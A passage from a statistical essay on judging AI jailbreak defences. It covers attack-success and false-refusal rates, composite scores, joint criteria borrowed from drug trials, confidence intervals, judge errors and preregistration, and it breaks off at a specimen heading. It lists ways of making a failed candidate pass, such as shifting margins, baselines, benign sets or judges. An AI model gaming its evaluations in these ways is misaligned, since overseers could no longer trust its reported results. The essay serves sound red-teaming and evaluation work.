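where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Moving the threshold changes *t*. Improving the classifier increases *d*, the distance between the attacks and the harmless requests.

The baseline's error rates imply that *t* is about 1.41 and *d* about 2.25. If we keep *d* the same and vary *t*, we get the baseline's threshold curve, which contains every pair of error rates that this classifier can reach. The values of *d* for A, B and C are about 2.79, 2.90 and 3.04. Here are three points on each curve:

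| Classifier | Attack success at 6% false positives | At 8% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24% | 20% | 11% |
| A | 11% | 8% | 4% |
| B | 9% | 7% | 3% |
| C | 7% | 5% | 2% |

The company can move along a row without any training, by changing the threshold, but it needs a better classifier to move down a column. For example, it could lower the baseline's threshold and truthfully announce that attack success had fallen from 20% to 11%. But the false-positive rate would have risen to 15%, and the classifier would be no better at telling attacks from harmless requests.

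At the baseline's false-positive rate of 8%, all three candidates beat the baseline, and C is the best. A passes too, although it failed both joint criteria. Its training worked, but its threshold is too strict. If the company raised the threshold until A's false-positive rate fell to 8%, attack success would be about 8%, still well below the baseline's 20%. A developer who looked only at A's original error rates might have discarded a useful classifier.

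Real classifiers' scores don't follow neat bell curves, and the threshold curves of two classifiers can cross. One may be better at a 1% false positive rate and the other at 10%, so the company should compare them at the rate it intends to use. It should also choose the threshold on a separate set of harmless requests, because a threshold that gives exactly 8% on the test set may give a different rate on new requests.

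OpenAI also held one measurement constant when it compared its image classifiers, but it chose the number of abusive images found instead of the false-positive rate.

The method is harder to apply to a chat model that has learned to refuse, because such a model has no threshold to adjust. Each version gives only one pair of error rates. A developer could train several versions with different proportions of harmless prompts that resemble attacks and compare those, but each pair of error rates would require a separate training run. Beating the baseline also doesn't make a model acceptable, since a classifier could do so at a false-positive rate of 50% and still be useless.

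### Combining the two rates into one score

A composite score puts both rates into a single number. The simplest is a weighted average of the percentage of attacks stopped and the percentage of harmless requests answered:

score = *w*(100 − *a*) + (1 − *w*)(100 − *f*)

Here *a* and *f* are percentages, and *w* is the weight on stopping attacks, which is 0.5 for equal weights and 0.75 for three-to-one weights. The last column below instead uses the harmonic mean of two percentages *p* and *q*, which is 2*pq* ÷ (*p* + *q*).

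| Model | Equal weights | Three-to-one weights | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.0 | 83.0 | 85.6 |
| A | 90.5 | 93.25 | 90.2 |
| B | 92.5 | 91.75 | 92.5 |
| C | 93.4 | 94.2 | 93.4 |
| Refuses everything | 50.0 | 75.0 | 0 |

If success means beating the baseline's score, all three candidates succeed in every column, even A, which has more false positives than the baseline. The main weakness of composite scores as success criteria is that an improvement on one measure can offset almost any loss on the other. With three-to-one weights, A could refuse 56% of harmless requests and still match the baseline's score.

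The weights can also decide which model looks better. B beats A with equal weights, but A beats B once stopping attacks counts for more than 1.8 times as much as answering harmless requests. The same happens with the FORTRESS results published by Scale Labs. OpenAI's o1 had a risk score of 19.38 and refused 5.05% of the harmless twins, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 12.96 and refused 21.07%. If we subtract each figure from 100 and average them equally, o1 leads by 87.8 to 83.0. If stopping attacks counts three times as much, Claude leads by 85.0 to 84.2, but that lead is smaller than the uncertainty in the risk scores, so the second ranking isn't secure.

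Any choice of weights implies a price for a successful attack, though people often choose weights like three to one because they sound moderate. The company's traffic has 999 harmless requests for every attack. If one point of attack success counts as much as three points of false positives, one successful attack counts as much as 2,997 false positives, or about $6,000 at $2 each. Equal weights imply about $2,000. If the company believes a successful attack costs $500, it should give false positives about four times the weight of attack success. A would then score 87.2, below the baseline's 89.6.

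#### Does a harmonic mean help?

A harmonic mean is more sensitive to the lower of its two numbers. HiveTrace, which runs a leaderboard for guard models, uses it to combine the share of safe content passed with the share of harmful content caught. It improves on an equally weighted average at the extremes, because it gives zero to a model that refuses everything or answers everything. But for A, B and C, the harmonic means are almost the same as the equally weighted averages because none of the rates is near zero, so the rule gives very little protection to a developer choosing between plausible candidates.

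HiveTrace also uses harmonic means to combine datasets into groups, so that good scores on easy datasets don't hide a bad one. This offers less protection than that suggests, because a model that scores 95 on nine datasets and 50 on a tenth still has a harmonic mean of 87. A separate minimum for each dataset would reveal the low score directly.

#### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

A composite score of this kind now ranks many of the leading models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its Safety Index in December 2026 and describes it in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index draws on five evaluations, including versions of FORTRESS and OR-Bench and a new test of whether refusals hold up against common attack techniques. It uses a "refusal-weighted mean" to combine the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that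 it answers.

A weighted mean can be arithmetic, geometric or harmonic, and the choice affects how it scores a model that refuses everything. With an arithmetic mean, that model's score equals the weight on refusals, so it would get 67 with two-to-one weights and 75 with three-to-one weights. If refusals get more weight, it would always score above 50, and a model that answered everything would score below 50. With a geometric or harmonic mean, both models would score zero. Readers need to know the type of mean as well as the weights to tell whether a score of 70 is good.

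Artificial Analysis says it favours refusals because its index concentrates on harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The index leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the correct response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where a lot depends on context.

This is a good reason to weight successful attacks heavily, but it doesn't justify giving false positives little weight. A request for a working weapon may have no legitimate use, but a harmless request on a similar topic often does. The index also includes offensive cybersecurity, where wrongful refusals can leave defenders without help, and self-harm, where a flat refusal can fail someone who needs support. The argument for favouring refusals is stronger for chemical and biological weapons than for either of these.

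NVIDIA and Microsoft have built the risk categories behind the index into tools for testing models and retraining them to reduce risks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), NVIDIA says the index helps teams "check that stronger safeguards preserve useful model behavior". The overall score can't show this by itself, because with three-to-one weights, A's score rises by more than 10 points while its false positives nearly double. A team that retrains a model has to check separately how often it refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones.

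The index also tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open models without separate safety classifiers. Defending an open model with a guard classifier would therefore not improve its score.

Composite scores can still help a company choose between candidates that have already passed a joint criterion. B and C both pass with a 2-point margin, and the company can choose between them using weights based on its costs. At $500 per attack, B scores higher, 93.4 to 92.4.

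### How drug trials handle two outcomes

Drug trials often have to combine several outcomes, or endpoints, in one decision. One approach applies two conditions to each patient. In a summary of its 2022 guidance, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, the US drug regulator FDA gives the example of transplanted pancreatic cells for type 1 diabetes. A patient counts as a success only if long-term blood sugar is in the normal range and episodes of dangerously low blood sugar have stopped.

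A developer can do something similar with attacks and their harmless twins by counting a pair as a success only if the model stops the attack and answers the twin. A model that refuses everything or answers everything would then score zero. But this score still combines two measurements, so a gain on one can offset a loss on the other. If the two outcomes in each pair were independent, the baseline would handle 73.6% of pairs correctly (0.80 × 0.92) and A would handle 81.6% (0.96 × 0.85), so A would again look like a success despite answering fewer of the harmless twins.

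Co-primary endpoints are closer to a joint criterion, because a drug has to show a benefit on each one across the whole trial. For instance, a trial of an Alzheimer's drug may have to show that patients do better both on memory tests and in daily life. A large improvement in memory wouldn't make up for a lack of improvement in daily life.

#### Why each test can use the full error level

The company measures the example's rates on only a sample, so a bad candidate may pass by luck. A statistical test limits the chance of this, called the Type I error rate. In drug trials the widely accepted limit is 2.5%, according to RAPS, an association for people who work in medical regulation.

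FDA explains that the more endpoints a trial analyses, the more likely it is to reach a false conclusion about at least one of them. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial tests four independent endpoints, each at a 2.5% significance level. The chance that at least one appears to show a benefit is 1 − 0.975⁴, or nearly 10%. A drug company that wants to claim success on any one of the four therefore has to make each test stricter.

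Co-primary endpoints don't need this correction, and FDA lists them among the cases that trials can handle without a statistical adjustment. To see why, take the joint criterion with a 2-point margin. The candidate should fail if either of two things is true:

*a* ≥ *a*₀ or *f* − *f*₀ > *δ*

The company declares success only if the candidate passes two tests, one for fewer successful attacks and one for fewer false positives. It designs each test so that a candidate that should fail has at most a 2.5% chance of passing.

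Suppose a candidate really does stop far more attacks, but its true false-positive rate has risen by slightly more than 2 points. It will almost always pass the attack test, and rightly so. To pass overall, it also has to get through the false-positive test by luck, which has a chance of at most 2.5%. If the attack half is the one that should fail, the same reasoning applies to the attack test. If both halves should fail, the candidate has to be lucky twice, which is less likely still. In every case,

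P(passes both tests) ≤ P(passes a test it should fail) ≤ 2.5%

This holds even if the two results are related.

Each half is tested at 2.5% because a candidate might be bad in only one way. Defensive fine-tuning often produces models that stop attacks very well but refuse too many harmless requests. Such a model would almost always pass the attack test, so if each test were relaxed to 15.8%, its chance of passing overall would be close to 15.8%. A candidate that should fail both halves would pass two independent tests only 2.5% of the time at the relaxed level, and 0.0625% of the time (0.025 × 0.025) with each test at 2.5%.

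Statisticians call this method an intersection-union test. A candidate should fail if it meets either bad condition (the union), and it passes only if it passes both tests (the intersection). Berger, in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1982), studied the method for manufactured goods that have to meet several standards. The buyer wants to limit the consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a product that fails a standard, while the manufacturer cares about the producer's risk, which is the chance that the buyer rejects a good product. Berger showed that accepting a product only if it passes a separate test for each property meets the chosen consumer's risk exactly and keeps the producer's risk as low as possible.

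*Hypothesis Testing*, lecture notes from Purdue University, illustrates the method with upholstery fabric. A buyer who needs fabric that is both strong and slow to burn has no use for a very strong fabric that catches fire easily, so averaging the two properties would not show whether a fabric meets both requirements.

The company can add requirements in the same way. It could set separate limits for ten attack families, for look-alikes and for ordinary requests, test each at 2.5%, and still have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a candidate that breaks any of them. If it instead declared success when any one of the ten families improved, the chance of a false success could reach 22% with independent tests. However, requiring every test to pass gives a good candidate more chances to fail through bad luck, and the company can reduce that risk only by collecting more data.

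## How much data does the verdict need?

The rates for the company's second assistant came from 200 attacks and 500 harmless requests, and different samples would have given slightly different rates. Suppose the company tests candidate C, which left false positives almost unchanged, on 1,000 new harmless requests. The baseline refuses 80 of them (8%) and C refuses 82 (8.2%). The measured rise of 0.2 points is well inside the 2-point margin, but the company needs to know how large the true rise could be.

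### The error in a difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the prompts in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible prompts. The standard error is the typical amount by which a result would vary from one such sample to the next. If the baseline's false-positive rate is *f*₀ and the candidate's is *f*, each measured on its own sample of *n* prompts, the standard error of the difference is

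SE = √(*f*₀(1 − *f*₀)/*n* + *f*(1 − *f*)/*n*)

For C, the standard error is 1.22 percentage points. A one-sided 95% upper bound is the measured rise plus 1.645 standard errors, or 0.2 + 1.645 × 1.22 = 2.2 points. The true rise could therefore be slightly above the 2-point margin, so C doesn't pass. C may still be within the margin, but the company hasn't yet ruled out a larger rise.

The same formula weakens some of AnchorRep's results on FalseReject, the set of 500 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. These are two-sided 95% intervals (1.96 standard errors either way), calculated from the published rates:

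| Model | Change in refusals (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | −4.4 | −10.4 to +1.6 |
| Mistral | −8.0 | −12.3 to −3.7 |
| Phi-3 | −5.0 | −10.5 to +0.5 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | +1.0 | −4.9 to +6.9 |
| Vicuna | +12.8 | +7.2 to +18.4 |

Only Mistral's fall and Vicuna's rise are clearly more than chance. Qwen's rate looks almost unchanged, but these figures are also consistent with a rise of nearly 7 points.

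### Comparing the answers prompt by prompt

The formula above treats the two models' results as unrelated. In fact both models answered the same 1,000 prompts, so the company can compare them one prompt at a time:

| | C answered | C refused |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline answered | 898 | 22 |
| Baseline refused | 20 | 60 |

C added 22 refusals and removed 20. With *x* new refusals and *y* removed ones, the paired standard error is

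SE = √(*x* + *y* − (*x* − *y*)²/*n*) ÷ *n*

which is √42 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.65 points. The upper bound falls to 0.2 + 1.645 × 0.65 = 1.3 points, and C passes (provided the company didn't pick it as the luckiest of many results).

If the baseline's and C's refusals were unrelated, the two models would have treated about 149 of the 1,000 prompts differently. They differed on only 42, because C is a fine-tuned copy of the baseline and mostly refuses the same prompts. An unusually difficult batch of prompts would raise both models' refusal rates, and most of that increase would cancel out when one rate is subtracted from the other.

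Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance because it requires no extra prompts. The company only has to keep each model's answer to each prompt. Readers who see only the two overall rates can't do the calculation, so Miller recommends that developers also publish the paired standard error and the correlation between the models' scores (about 0.72 here).

These bounds allow a 5% chance of passing a candidate that should fail. To meet the 2.5% limit used in drug trials, the company would add 1.96 standard errors instead of 1.645. The bounds would then be 2.6 points without pairing and 1.5 with it, and the verdicts would stay the same.

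### When no attack succeeds

If no attack succeeds, the standard error formula gives zero, as if the result were certain. A better approach is to ask how high the true success rate could be without making a run of failures very unlikely. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

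| Attacks tried, none successful | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |

Wertheizer and colleagues tested AnchorRep by building attacks on two other models, Mistral and Qwen, and trying them on the defended Llama-3. They report that all 25 attacks from each model failed, as did a third set made by choosing the more promising of the two for each prompt. All three sets appear to use the same 25 prompts, and the third contains no new attacks, so the results can't be combined into 0 successes in 75 attempts.

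A result of 0 successful attacks out of 25 is compatible with a true success rate of 11%. It is also weak evidence that the defence did anything, because only about 2.5% of transferred attacks succeeded against the original Llama-3 in the main test. At that rate, all 25 attacks would fail more than half the time (0.975^25 = 53%).

For small counts above zero, the usual choice is the Wilson interval:

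(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the measured rate and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) reports attack success rates with intervals of this kind. Its defence uses a small classifier to monitor the model's internal activity and pushes that activity towards refusal when the classifier flags a prompt, without fine-tuning the model. On the open model Falcon-Mamba-7B, one kind of attack succeeded on 98.0% of 200 harmful prompts without the defence and 5.0% with it, with an interval of 2.7% to 9.0%. Candidate C also let through 10 of 200 attacks, so its interval is the same.

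These calculations account only for chance in drawing prompts from one source, and a different source can give a result far outside the interval. In Bosco and Srinivasan's test of 100 harmless prompts, the classifier never fired, so the refusal rate stayed at 12.0%. By the rule above, the classifier's true false-positive rate on such prompts could be as high as 3%, but they report a rate of 21% on OR-Bench's hard prompts. They acknowledge that the first test was weak because they had trained the classifier on similar prompts.

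### Ten versions of one question

So far every prompt has counted as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the company wrote 100 harmless questions and put each into ten templates, such as a role-play, a short story and a formal letter. If C wrongly refuses one version of a question, it will probably refuse some of the others, so the 1,000 prompts contain less information than 1,000 unrelated ones would.

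Miller handles this with clustered standard errors. Score each prompt *d* = 1 for a new refusal, −1 for a removed one and 0 for no change, and let *d̄* be the average. For each question, add up the deviations *d* − *d̄* over its ten versions, and square the total. Then

SE = √(sum of the squared totals) ÷ *n*

If the deviations of a question's versions are unrelated, they mostly cancel when added together, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they tend to be in the same direction, their sums are large, which makes the standard error large too.

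On MGSM, a test that puts 250 mathematics problems into ten languages each, Miller found that the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.88 times the ordinary one. The ratio was about 3 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but only 1.1 on RACE-H, another reading test. If the company's data had the same ratio as MGSM, C's paired standard error would rise from 0.65 to 1.22 points and its upper bound to 2.2, and C would fail again. The MGSM ratio comes from one model's mathematics scores rather than a change in refusals, so the company should calculate the ratio from its own data.

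AnchorRep's main test has the same structure. Its 2,000 attacks consist of 100 harmful prompts for each of 20 source models. After checking the judge's verdicts by hand, the researchers found no successful attacks against the defended Vicuna or Phi-3. If the 2,000 attacks were independent, the true success rate would be at most 0.15%. If the 20 source models shared the same 100 prompts, and attacks using the same prompt tended to succeed or fail together, the bound could be as high as 3%.

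Repeated answers to one prompt are a cluster too. They can reduce the variance caused by randomness in a model's responses, but not the variance caused by the choice of prompts. In an example where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across prompts, Miller calculates that four answers per prompt cut the total variance by half, and that no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. He also advises against lowering the model's sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are) just to get steadier results, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance between prompts.

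### One training run or several

All of these intervals describe a single checkpoint, which is enough if the company only wants to decide whether to deploy C. To claim that the training method works, it has to repeat the training with different random seeds, because another seed could produce a worse model.

Suppose the company trains models on C's recipe with three seeds, and the false-positive rate rises by 0.2, 1.6 and −0.3 points. The average rise is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.98, and the standard error of the average is 0.98 ÷ √3 = 0.57. Because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, the multiplier for a 95% upper bound is 2.92 instead of 1.645. The bound is 0.5 + 2.92 × 0.57, or about 2.2 points. The company could deploy C but still couldn't claim that its method keeps false positives within the margin.

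AnchorRep's headline results come from one seed. To check them, Wertheizer and colleagues trained each of the five models on four different sets of 30 harmful prompts. The highest of Llama-3's three attack success rates was 2%, 0%, 0% and 4% in the four runs, and the highest rate in all 20 runs was 5%, for Mistral. This is good evidence that the low attack success wasn't a fluke, although the extra runs may have trained on some of the prompts used in the test. But the comparison covers only attack success, and variation in false positives matters more here because small changes to AnchorRep's settings had large effects on over-refusal.

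Bosco and Srinivasan also repeated their main experiment with three seeds and report a pooled attack success rate of 3.3%, with an interval of 2.2% to 5.1%. That interval matches 20 successes in 600 independent attempts. If the three seeds reused the same 200 prompts, the attempts were clustered and the interval is too narrow. In the extreme case, where each prompt gave the same result with all three seeds, the correct interval would be about 1.6% to 6.8%.

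### Errors made by the judge

More prompts don't correct a biased judge, but the company can correct refusal rates in the same way as attack success rates. If a judge detects a share *s* of real refusals and wrongly flags a share *f* of proper answers, the true rate *a* behind a reported rate *r* is

*a* = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the company's judge detects 90% of refusals and wrongly flags 2% of answers. Correcting for these errors changes the baseline's reported 8% to 6.8% and C's 8.2% to 7.0%. The correction divides both the rise and its standard error by 0.88, so the paired upper bound goes from 1.3 to 1.4 points and C still passes. If the judge detected only 65% of refusals and wrongly flagged 5% of answers, the divisor would be 0.60, the bound would be 2.1 points, and C would fail. These bounds assume the judge's error rates are known exactly. If the company estimated those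 rates from a few hundred labelled responses, the true uncertainty is larger.

If the judge wrongly flagged 2% of the baseline's answers but 3.5% of C's, that alone would add about 1.4 points to the reported rise. A larger test would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

AnchorRep shows how badly a correction can go when the error rates come from other responses. Wertheizer and colleagues tested their automated judge on 500 labelled responses. It detected 144 of 200 harmful ones (72%) and wrongly flagged 26 of the other 300 (8.7%). Applied to a reported attack success rate of 1.1%, those figures give

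(0.011 − 0.087) ÷ (0.72 − 0.087) = −12%

which is impossible. A judge that wrongly flagged 8.7% of failed attacks would report at least 8.7% even if no attack succeeded, so its false-alarm rate on the defended models must have been much lower than on the labelled set.

The researchers instead checked flagged responses by hand for both the original and the defended models. They also looked for attacks that the judge had missed, but they describe doing so only for the original models. For Llama-3, one comparison gives automated rates of 2.48% before the defence and 2.85% after, as though it had made the model slightly easier to attack. The hand-checked rates are 1.49% and 0.43%. (Another table in the paper puts the automated rate after the defence at 1.1%, so the size of the correction is unclear.)

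For Qwen, the hand-checked rate of successful attacks fell only from 1.14% to 0.95% (from about 23 to 19 out of 2,020). Even if every attack was independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.4. The paper counts this run as a success, but it would fail the attack requirement of a joint criterion. The baseline rate was already so low that a test of this size couldn't show an improvement.

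Bosco and Srinivasan had two people label responses without knowing which condition each came from. Their main judge agreed with the consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses, and all of its few errors were safe responses counted as successful attacks. With only 97 responses, the 95% interval for the agreement is about 88% to 98%. The choice of judge affected their results more than the choice of prompts did. Attack success fell from 98% to 5% after the defence according to one judge, and from 78% to 2% according to another.

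### Planning the test

The power of a test is the chance that a good candidate passes it. Under a joint criterion, the candidate has to pass two tests, one for successful attacks and one for false positives. If each test has the usual 80% power and the two use unrelated prompts, the chance of passing both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so a company would reject more than a third of good candidates. To reach 80% power overall, each test needs about 89%.

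Miller gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a difference between two models. Adapted to a test with a margin, it is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *V* ÷ *D*²

Here *z*₁ is 1.96 for a 2.5% chance of passing a bad candidate, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. *V* is the variance each prompt contributes. For paired answers, it is roughly the share of prompts on which the models differ, which is 0.042 for C. *D* is the distance between the true result and the point at which the candidate should fail. If C's true rise is 0.2 percentage points and the margin is 2, *D* is 1.8 percentage points, or 0.018.

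| What C has to show | Prompts for 80% power | Prompts for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer successful attacks than the baseline | 73 | 97 |
| At most half as many successful attacks | 275 | 368 |
| False positives within the margin, paired | 1,020 | 1,360 |
| The same, unpaired | 3,610 | 4,830 |
| The same, paired, if the true rise is 1 point | 3,300 | 4,410 |

False positives are harder to test than attack success, because the company is trying to rule out a rise of only 2 points in false positives, while C's attack success fell by 15 points. With the 500 harmless requests in its original test, C would have had only about a 50% chance of passing, even with pairing. Miller gives an example of similar scale, in which detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power takes 969 questions. He suggests that new tests should contain at least 1,000.

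The company can reach about 80% power overall with 368 attacks and 1,360 harmless prompts, which gives 90% power on each half of the criterion. It can also get there with about 640 attacks, which raises power on the easier half to 99%, and roughly 1,040 harmless prompts. The better plan depends on which kind of prompt costs more to write and judge.

Under the strict rule that both rates must fall, no amount of data would help C, since its true false-positive rate isn't lower than the baseline's. A wider margin sharply reduces the number of prompts needed because *D* is squared, but the company should base the margin on how much harm refusals do, not on its testing budget. Clustering increases the number needed. If the harmless prompts were as closely related as MGSM's translations, the numbers would have to be multiplied by 1.88², raising the 1,020 paired prompts to about 3,600.

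## What does fixing the criteria in advance prevent?

These sample sizes assume that the company plans one test, runs it once and accepts the result. But the company can change the test after seeing the results, and a well-chosen change can turn a failure into a pass without improving the model. If the company has fixed its criteria in advance, it can't do this without breaking a written commitment.

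### How to make a failed run pass

Candidate A cut attack success from 20% to 4% but raised false positives from 8% to 15%, so it fails with a 2-point margin. An employee who wanted A to pass could try any of these changes:

| What changes | How it helps A |
|---|---|
| Margin | An 8-point margin covers A's 7-point rise. |
| Weights | A composite score with three-to-one weights puts A well above the baseline. |
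| Baseline | Compared with an older assistant that refused 16% of harmless requests, A looks like an improvement. |
| Benign set | If most of A's new refusals are of look-alikes, a set of ordinary requests hides them. |
| Judge | A judge that searches for stock refusal phrases misses polite deflections. |
| Checkpoint | Another checkpoint from the same run may have been luckier on the test prompts. |

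The employee could defend several of these in good faith. For example, a wide margin makes sense when attacks do a lot of harm. But nobody would have looked for that argument if A had passed with a narrow margin.

In some published runs, the choice of harmless prompts alone would decide whether the model passes. AnchorRep's Mistral model improved on FalseReject but got worse on OR-Bench Hard, and one of the mixed 8B models that Gupta and colleagues trained roughly matched its control on one set of look-alikes but refused far more of another. Both papers report both sets, but a developer who chose one set after seeing the results could have reported either a pass or a failure. A larger sample wouldn't have prevented this, because the sets themselves differ.

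A developer can also repeat the training and testing and report only the better result. Akram and colleagues trained and tested one configuration of their defence twice without fixing a random seed. Their composite "resilience" score was 72.0 the first time and 81.0 the second. Reporting only the second run would have added nine points without any change to the method. They published both scores and identified the composite as their least stable measure.

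### Twenty looks at a bad candidate

Suppose a candidate stops far more attacks than the baseline, but its true rise in false positives is just over the margin. It should fail, and one test at the 5% level passes it 5% of the time. Now suppose the company has four checkpoints like this, tries each on five benign sets, and declares success if any of the 20 results passes. If the 20 looks are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

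1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

With each test at the stricter 2.5% level, it would still be 40%.

Real looks are seldom independent. Four checkpoints from one run are similar models answering the same prompts, so they tend to be lucky or unlucky together. If every pair of looks has the same correlation and the errors follow bell curves, the chances are:

| Correlation between looks | Chance of at least one false success in 20 |
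|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 34% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 1 | 5% |

In the company's case, the five benign sets contain different prompts, so their sampling errors are unrelated. If the four checkpoints behaved identically, the company would have only five independent comparisons, and the chance would be 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. The chance is therefore between 23% and 64%, depending on how much the checkpoints differ.

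Picking the best result also exaggerates how good it is. The best of 20 independent estimates of the same true value is, on average, 1.87 standard errors too favourable. Candidate C's paired standard error is 0.65 points, so this would overstate its performance by about 1.2 points, over half the company's margin.

Luck of this kind helps only borderline candidates pass. If A's true rise is 7 points, even many looks at a well-sized test will almost never show a rise under 2 points. Changing the margin, baseline or benign set can let A pass on the first test, so the company has to fix those choices in advance even if it plans only one test.

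*SafeRestore* (2026), which tests a system for restoring industrial images, specified one rule for choosing thresholds in its protocol. After getting the main results, the researchers tried two other rules on the same data, and one of them produced two passing results. They chose not to adopt that rule. They write that a later study would have to name one rule beforehand, correct for the number of rules tried, or test the chosen rule on fresh data.

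The company has the same options. It could correct for 20 looks by testing each at the 0.25% level instead of 5%, but it would then need more than twice as many prompts for the same power. Choosing freely on one set of prompts and testing that choice once on another usually takes fewer prompts. If the company requires all five benign sets to pass, it needs no correction, as with co-primary endpoints.

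### From drug trials to machine learning

Medicine adopted registration first. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, notes that registration had long been required for clinical trials, and that ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register opened in 2000, now holds more than half a million entries. Psychologists adopted it after a project to repeat published experiments found statistically significant results in only 36% of the repeats, compared with 97% of the original studies. The effects in the repeats were also about half as large.

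An influential 2018 paper by Nosek and colleagues, *The preregistration revolution*, supplied much of the argument for fixing criteria in advance. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, summarise its distinction between prediction and postdiction. A researcher who explains a result after seeing it can easily mistake the explanation for something the experiment tested. A dated record lets readers tell predictions from later explanations. According to Vaccaro, registered studies in psychology tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting could explain this, but researchers who choose to register may also differ in other ways.

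In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) argue that a researcher who tries several ideas on a benchmark and publishes the best one is doing much the same as a psychologist who invents a hypothesis after seeing the results. They acknowledge a dispute about whether preregistration suits exploratory work such as tuning a training run. They suggest registering the method of selection instead of the settings, because a developer can't know beforehand which checkpoint will be best but can say how it will choose one.

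The machine-learning conference NeurIPS tried a stronger version at workshops in 2020 and 2021, where researchers submitted papers without experimental results and reviewers judged the argument and the design. *The pre-registration experiment*, NeurIPS's proposal for the first workshop, argued that the field rewards beating the previous best score, so researchers leave out negative results and other groups waste time repeating them. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams say that the workshops were small, with few submissions compared with the main conferences, and that AI research venues didn't require registration in 2025.

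*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes that researchers make two records. Before training, they record the question, the data, the measures of success and the baselines. They make the second record before they open the test data, which they should use only once. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher using the same data and model could predict with nearly 100% accuracy whether a social-media post would get at least ten reposts, but could explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. The first task is easy because few posts reach ten. If nothing was recorded before training, a researcher could try both tasks and publish only the first result, without ever touching the test data.

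Hofman and colleagues also interviewed machine-learning researchers who had used their template on an exercise, and concluded that several might have produced biased estimates without it. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how much bias registration removes.

Vaccaro extends the idea to experiments in which AI agents are the subjects. She tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. The test covered 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Some combinations showed strong anchoring, some none, and some the reverse, so readers may learn little from a single reported combination. The spread doesn't measure how far a researcher could mislead readers about one model, because part of it must come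 from real differences between models and questions.

### Does registration work if the company can rehearse?

Unlike a drug trial, a training run can be done entirely in private, so the company can look at the results before it registers a plan. Vaccaro answers six objections to registration, and some of her answers hold up better against this problem than others.

Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because a researcher can search through settings until one works. She notes that re-analysing existing medical studies also costs almost nothing, yet registers for such reviews have wide support. She explains why a commitment would be valuable, but not why it would bind anyone. Fine-tuning costs more than a dollar, but a company that can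 afford one run can often afford several, and testing a finished checkpoint on another benign set costs little.

Vaccaro proposes disclosure in response to the objection that researchers can manipulate registration. In her template, researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether early results shaped their hypotheses, and they confirm that they haven't started collecting the data. She concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie, but says that a record makes lying riskier. Disclosure works well for an honest company whose staff might otherwise forget failed runs, but it is weak protection against a dishonest company because no outsider sees its private runs.

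A better safeguard is to make private rehearsals of the test useless. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering an experiment for a model that no developer has released yet, so nobody can have run the experiment beforehand. A company that trains its own model can't do that, but it can let an outside tester choose the test prompts and keep them secret until the candidate is final. A borderline candidate that passed a private rehearsal by luck then has the usual 5% chance of passing the real test.

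Some private repetition is also legitimate. If the company trains ten models with different seeds and one really makes fewer errors, it can deploy that one, and a test on fresh prompts will confirm the choice. But any claim about the training recipe has to be based on all ten models.

Vaccaro rightly rejects the charge that registration favours significance tests, since a researcher can just as well register an estimate, a threshold or a prediction. The joint criterion with a margin is a decision rule, and the company could apply it to intervals without using a p-value.

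Her answer on exploration also holds, though following it requires more data and causes delay. She says researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results as exploratory and confirm them separately. If the company notices that A would pass with a different blocking threshold, it can register that threshold and run a second test. It will need another thousand or more harmless prompts, and attackers will go on exploiting the old model during the test. (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers associated registration with more stress and longer projects but still recommended it.) If the attacks are serious, the company could reasonably deploy A before the second test is finished, as long as it doesn't call the run a success yet.

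In reply to the remaining two objections, Vaccaro agrees that published code lets other people repeat the final test, but points out that it doesn't reveal earlier versions. She also agrees that any single registered test is somewhat arbitrary, and suggests registering a range of tests with a rule for combining them. For example, the company could register three judges and count the least favourable result.

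### A specimen registration

This specimen is for a new run on the company's second assistant. All the details are invented.

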